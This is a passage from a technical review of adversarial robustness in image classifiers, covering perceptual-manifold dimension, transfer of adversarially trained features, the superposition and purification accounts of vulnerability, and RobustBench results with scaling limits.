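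The linear projection only roughly approximates the manifold. Suppose the data form a circle of radius 1. The circle has one intrinsic dimension, but PCA needs two directions to reconstruct it, so the centre has a projection error of zero even though it is 1 away from every data point. A curved manifold in a deep layer can have many such points, which the method would count as on-manifold.

Two experiments come closer to testing the explanation. On Yelp reviews, Altinisik and colleagues perturbed BERT at eight depths and found that robustness increased with depth while standard accuracy hardly changed. They also trained an image transformer and LLaMA-2 adversarially at the last layer only, and both models were about as fragile as after standard training. Both outcomes match the prediction. But in BERT, later layers have a lower dimension and are also closer to the output, so the first experiment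 can't separate the two effects. A network whose dimension falls and then rises again would be a better test.

### The set of images a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues measure a different dimension, that of a network's perceptual manifold for a class. They define this manifold as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to the class with high confidence, usually a probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", the set includes photographs of cats and also any noise pattern that the network confidently labels "cat".

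They sample this set with a search that resembles PGD but has no perturbation radius. Each search starts from an image whose pixel values are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and changes them within that range until the probability of the class exceeds the threshold.

They collect up to a million samples and estimate the dimension in two ways. One is the two-nearest-neighbour method, which gives only a lower bound in such high dimensions. The other is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it equals

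(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

This is D if all the variances are equal and 1 if only one of them is above zero.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. For a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues describe networks as exponentially misaligned with human perception. They argue that adversarial examples exist because a set of such high dimension fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it.

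They found similar dimensions for CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. A meaningless string of letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom". They counted an image as part of a text's perceptual manifold only if CLIP gave the pair a similarity of at least 0.6. Photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple description, so a typical photograph of a cat is outside CLIP's manifold for "a photo of a cat".

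### Eighteen networks

The dimension gap between pixels and photographs is the same for all CIFAR-10 networks, so it can't explain why some are more robust than others. Perceptual manifolds, however, differ between networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from a public leaderboard, with robust accuracy from 0% to over 70% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The more robust networks clearly tended to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds. In the most robust ones, the average participation ratio was about 250 and the average two-nearest-neighbour estimate was about 150, both still far above the values for photographs.

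The dimension also varied between classes. For a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all the samples looked like noise. For a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the ratio was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer, and samples from these classes showed recognisable animals.

Salvatore and colleagues also measured the distance from each search's starting noise to its endpoint. The squared ℓ₂ distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest. Distances were slightly shorter when searches started from photographs, but the ranking of the networks was similar. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

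A simple model shows why dimension might affect distance. It treats the perceptual manifold as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in D-dimensional image space. The squared distance between two random images averages 1/6 per coordinate, so the D − d directions outside the ellipsoid contribute an average of (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid, or about 509 for d = 20 and D = 3,072. This contribution is zero when d = D. In the paper's simulation, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d increased.

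Even a squared distance of 50 is too large for an ordinary adversarial example, because the longest perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has a squared length of about 3. The model therefore shows how a higher dimension brings the set closer, but not that the set gets close enough to explain the attacks.

### What the dimension of a perceptual manifold means

Strictly speaking, every perceptual manifold has the same dimension. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95 for "cat", any small enough change to the image leaves the probability above 0.9, because the output is continuous. The set of images above 0.9 therefore extends in all 3,072 directions around that image, whether or not the network is robust. The estimates must reflect something else, such as the set's shape or how the search samples it.

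The starting noise has a large effect on the participation ratio. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and 130,800 at ImageNet's, almost exactly the values for the standard networks. In these networks, the search stops after a tiny step, so the samples are still essentially the starting noise.

For robust networks, the search travels further and adds a pattern to the original noise. Suppose this pattern varies along 100 directions, with a total variance of 200, and the noise remains in full. The participation ratio then falls from 3,072 to about 460, although the samples still vary in every direction. The ratio therefore falls partly because the search travels further, and this alone produces part of its correlation with distance.

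The comparison with human perception has a similar problem. People still recognise a cat in a photograph after a little noise is added to every pixel, so the set of images they call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions. The dimension of about 10 describes a collection of photographs, only a small part of that set.

### Cause or consequence

The 18 networks show only a correlation between low dimension and robustness, because nobody trained any of them to have a low-dimensional perceptual manifold. Most of them come from variants of adversarial training on the same dataset, so they aren't 18 independent tests. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly around the training images. If the output also changes more slowly elsewhere, the search has to move further from noise and the measured dimension falls. The low dimension could therefore result from whatever makes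 the network robust.

Differences in confidence could also produce part of the correlation. Robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60–70% on CIFAR-10 test images, while standard networks often give it 95% or more, so a threshold of 0.9 is much harder for robust networks to reach. Dividing all of a network's scores by the same number greater than 1 lowers its confidence without changing any prediction. Robust accuracy stays the same, but the perceptual manifold shrinks and the search has to go further to reach it.

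Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks can't become robust without a lower-dimensional perceptual manifold. The earlier toy case is a counterexample, at least for simple data. For both the robust score x₁ and the fragile score x₁ + 10x₂, the inputs scoring above a given threshold fill half the plane, so the two sets have the same dimension. The scores differ in robustness because their boundaries are oriented differently relative to the data.

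Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each perceptual manifold with those in photographs of the same class. In standard networks the directions matched no better than chance, and in the most robust networks only slightly better. Adversarial training reduced the participation ratio more than tenfold but did not bring the manifolds' directions much closer to those of the photographs.

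## Features of adversarially trained image networks

If adversarial training gives a network better features, those features should also be useful for other tasks. Researchers can test this with transfer learning, in which they train a network on one large dataset and then retrain part or all of it for a new task.

### Reusing robust networks for new tasks

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared networks trained on ImageNet with standard and adversarial training. It tested them on new tasks, which were 12 image classification problems, finding objects in a scene, and tracing their outlines. The robust networks consistently did as well as the standard ones or better, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet.

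Adversarial training therefore does more than discard useful information. The result doesn't show whether the training cleans up old features or learns new robust ones, since either could transfer well. The result is also six years old, and there seems to be no similar comparison for today's large pretrained networks. Recent work, such as that of Ngnawé and colleagues, mostly starts from standard-trained networks and tries to make them robust on the new task.

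Features that transfer well are not necessarily the ones people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet networks, including 17 from a public leaderboard, and found that robustness does not guarantee that a network categorizes images as people do. This agrees with the finding that even the most robust networks have perceptual manifolds whose directions barely match those of photographs.

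### Passing robustness on to a later task

Transfer can also save computation. Training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 takes about an hour on one graphics card with standard training and 20 hours with adversarial training. One group could do the adversarial training once, and everyone else could then use standard training to add a new output layer. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains when the resulting network is robust.

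Xing and colleagues use the sparse coding model from the purification theory, in which each input contains about k of d perpendicular patterns. A hidden unit in their network passes on its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit may contain up to m patterns, all of similar strength. They compare the best solutions under each training loss and don't analyze gradient descent.

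A short attack can't switch units on, so it acts only through the patterns in units that are already on. Let θⱼ be the network's total weight on pattern j, and let S be the largest change in the output per unit of ℓ₂ perturbation. Then

√(sum of θⱼ² over the active patterns) ≤ S ≤ √(sum of θⱼ² over all patterns)

S equals the lower bound when every unit contains a single pattern, and the upper bound when every unit is on. With d = 10,000, k = 27 and all weights equal to 1, the bounds are about 5 and 100. If each unit stores a fixed group of ten patterns, the 27 active patterns switch on about 27 units, which exposes about 270 patterns to the attacker and raises S to about 16. Grouping does no harm on natural inputs, because the inactive patterns contribute nothing. Only the adversarial loss, not the standard loss, therefore favours units with single patterns.

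If every pattern is active in every input, the two bounds are equal. The attacker can then reach all the patterns no matter how the units store them, so purification brings no benefit.

For a later task, Xing and colleagues keep the hidden layer fixed and train the output layer in the standard way. The new inputs must consist of the same patterns, but the labels can differ. If every hidden unit contains exactly one pattern, an attack of radius ε raises the loss on the new task by only about ε√k. Some hidden layers that minimise the standard pretraining loss lead to a much larger rise.

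The theorem shows that fragile hidden layers exist, but not that standard training produces them. It also assumes perfect purification, whereas the result for adversarial training allows a small share of units to keep several patterns. Because each unit in the theory holds only a few patterns of similar strength, the theory excludes the faint mixture of thousands of patterns that Allen-Zhu and Li blame for fragility.

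Xing and colleagues prove a related result for contrastive learning, which needs no class labels. The network learns to tell whether two images are views of the same thing, using the dot product of their hidden representations. Suppose an attacker adds to one image a little of a pattern it lacks. If the other image shows the same thing, it lacks the pattern too, so the dot product multiplies the change by zero. If the other image shows something else, it may contain the pattern, and then the dot product changes. Adversarial training therefore purifies the units almost entirely through pairs of unrelated images.

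They tested the idea with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. After pretraining, they replaced the last layer and trained only the new one:

| Pretraining | Training of the new last layer | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Standard | 84.7% | 42.9% |
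| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Standard | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

After adversarial pretraining with labels, a last layer trained the standard way reached 89% of the robust accuracy of one trained adversarially. Hua and colleagues found 87% in transformers. The results in the table use the same dataset for pretraining and the later task, but Xing and colleagues report similar results after pretraining on CIFAR-100.

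The experiment confirms that robustness carries over, but it doesn't show that purification is the reason. If a small change to an image barely changes the responses of the last hidden layer, any output layer with moderate weights will be robust, whatever the hidden units contain. Pictures of the first-layer filters are more direct evidence. Filters from adversarial training tend to have fewer colours each, which at best suggests purification.

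### More features than dimensions

Allen-Zhu and Li's model has as many dimensions as patterns, so each pattern can have its own direction. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap slightly. The overlaps rarely matter because only a few features are present in any one input.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. Any two directions then have a dot product of about 0.2, ignoring the sign. The network reads a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the layer's output with that feature's direction, so one unrelated feature at full strength shifts the reading by about 0.2, which a threshold can block. An attacker can instead change all 100 features slightly, raising or lowering each so that the shifts add up. If these changes form a vector of length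 s, they shift the reading by s√(100/20) ≈ 2.2s, compared with s if the directions were perpendicular.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. In small networks trained to compress and reconstruct their inputs, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper made only tentative claims about how much superposition explains vulnerability in practice.

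Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 hidden units. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was present, since networks store more features when features are rarer. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but it dipped when the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

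Training the same networks on an equal mixture of natural and attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined closely, it also halved the average overlap. The robust networks were often even less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions must matter as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to measure superposition indirectly in image networks, whose true features are unknown. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's output by adding up a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ₂ radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of entries, the autoencoders had smaller reconstruction errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't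 think of another explanation.

An autoencoder can reconstruct one network's responses better than another's even if neither network has any superposition. Suppose one network responds to an image with 10 perpendicular features and another with 40. An autoencoder limited to 8 entries loses much more of the second network's response. Adversarial training could therefore lower the autoencoder's error by making the network ignore faint textures, without reducing superposition. Purification would also make responses sparser, and Allen-Zhu and Li's image reconstructions are consistent with this.

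In the last stage of the network, natural images activated an average of 126 entries in the autoencoder's dictionary, compared with 128 for images altered by one-step attacks and 351 for images attacked with PGD. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many unrelated features, but the one-step result suggests that not all attacks do.

### Predicting an attack from overlapping features

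In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task for which they could calculate the best attack exactly. Each input contains several numbers that count as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

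A network can store four classes in two dimensions by representing class 1 as "right", class 2 as "up", class 3 as "left" and class 4 as "down". An input with evidence of 0.6 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2 is then represented by the point (0.6, 0.5), and the network correctly predicts class 1. An attacker can change the prediction to class 2 by raising only the evidence for class 3, from 0 to 0.2. This moves the point to (0.4, 0.5), although class 1 still has the most evidence.

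In general, let W be the matrix that maps the input to the hidden layer, and let w_s and w_t be the directions from which the network reads the original class s and the target class t. The best ℓ₂ attack is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions. None of 1,000 attempted attacks then produced an adversarial example, since an attack could change the answer only by changing which class really had the most evidence.

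The same set-up may explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues made neighbouring classes more likely to appear together, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. In the purification and cluster models, attacks transfer because every network is sensitive to one direction determined by the data, whereas here the data determine the whole arrangement of features.

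Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output on four image datasets. For each attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed the score of every class other than the original and the target. They compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

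The high values are less impressive than they look because an attack can't push a two-dimensional hidden response in many different ways. If the classes were spread evenly around a circle, an attack that moved the response in a random direction on the correct side would give an average correlation of about 0.64. The two-dimensional network was also only 59% accurate on natural images, compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. In the more realistic ten-dimensional network, overlaps between classes explain little of the attack's pattern.

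Weight decay can also narrow a layer that wasn't designed to be narrow. When Stevinson and colleagues left out the added layer and raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that weight decay may make networks more vulnerable, whereas in the model of Melamed and colleagues it removes leftover random weights and makes networks more robust. However, the correlation describes the form of an attack, not how large it has to be.

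### Superposition compared with purification

In both accounts, an attacker weakly activates many features that are absent from the input, in combinations that are rare in natural data. The two accounts differ on why the network responds.

In the purification account, gradient descent produces the weakness even though the patterns are perpendicular, and adversarial training can remove it without giving up any pattern. In the superposition account, the weakness comes from overlaps between features, which are unavoidable when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A network of fixed size can then become more robust only by storing fewer features or arranging them better. This would help explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, which purification leaves unexplained.

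Allen-Zhu and Li prove that superposition isn't necessary for fragility, and Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient. A decisive experiment would be to make a layer much wider while keeping the data and the features the same. Standard training should then give a more robust network if superposition is the cause, but the extra width should help much less if the cause is dense mixtures.

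### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 correctly classifies 44.04% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the best score that has held up, 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists its network first.

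Bunzel's figure of 75.28% robust accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 network is too high. The network adds a step called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network to suppress small variations in the hidden responses. MeanSparse also interferes with the gradients that attacks follow. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, robust accuracy drops to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The robust accuracy of a second network with MeanSparse fell from 72.08% to 68.94%.

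The best leaderboard results for the two harder datasets use MeanSparse as well, so they may also be too high:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a large improvement if they used the usual radius of 4/255. They credit larger networks and more synthetic training images.

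### What more data and computation can achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on scale. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by generators of varying quality. For N weights and D perfectly realistic images, the formula they fitted is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Less realistic images raise both B and E. With good images, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate.

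They used the formula to choose the size of their record network, which trained on 500 million samples. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. Training the record network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

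To see what the last 10% consists of, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming the three would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, the attack had made the image look like a different class, and most of the three people made the same mistake as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

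The agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly luck. One comes from extrapolating a curve across about nine orders of magnitude, and the other from three people who were familiar with the project. The human figure also depends on which network the attacker targets. Attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so the human ceiling could fall as networks become more robust.

### Where the remaining errors come from

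The theorems on adversarial training bring robust error close to zero under favourable conditions, while the best CIFAR-10 network gets 26% of attacked images wrong. About 7 of those percentage points come from images that no longer show their labelled class. The theorems exclude this case by assuming that the attack leaves enough of the true signal in place. The other 19 points need an explanation, and each account suggests a different one:

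| Account | Likely source of the remaining errors |
|---|---|
| Feature purification | Training attacks too weak to remove the whole mixture, or patterns that don't occur independently |
| Patch model | Images whose robust features are too faint to outweigh the attack |
| Averaged clusters | Subclasses that share a label and that the network still merges |
| Dimension gap | Too few examples to fill the space around the data |
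| Robust overfitting | Images that the network can fit only by memorising their noise |
| Superposition | Too few dimensions to keep the features apart |

Overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause of limited robust accuracy. In the scaling experiments used to derive the formula, the network saw almost every training image only once, so memorising images would have helped little, yet robust accuracy was still limited.

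A result from Bartoldson and colleagues gives some evidence against a shortage of dimensions. They used the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, but trained a network with less than a third as many weights and half as many channels per layer on more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. At that size, the network was limited more by data than by room for features, which fits the accounts in which robustness needs many more examples than accuracy does.
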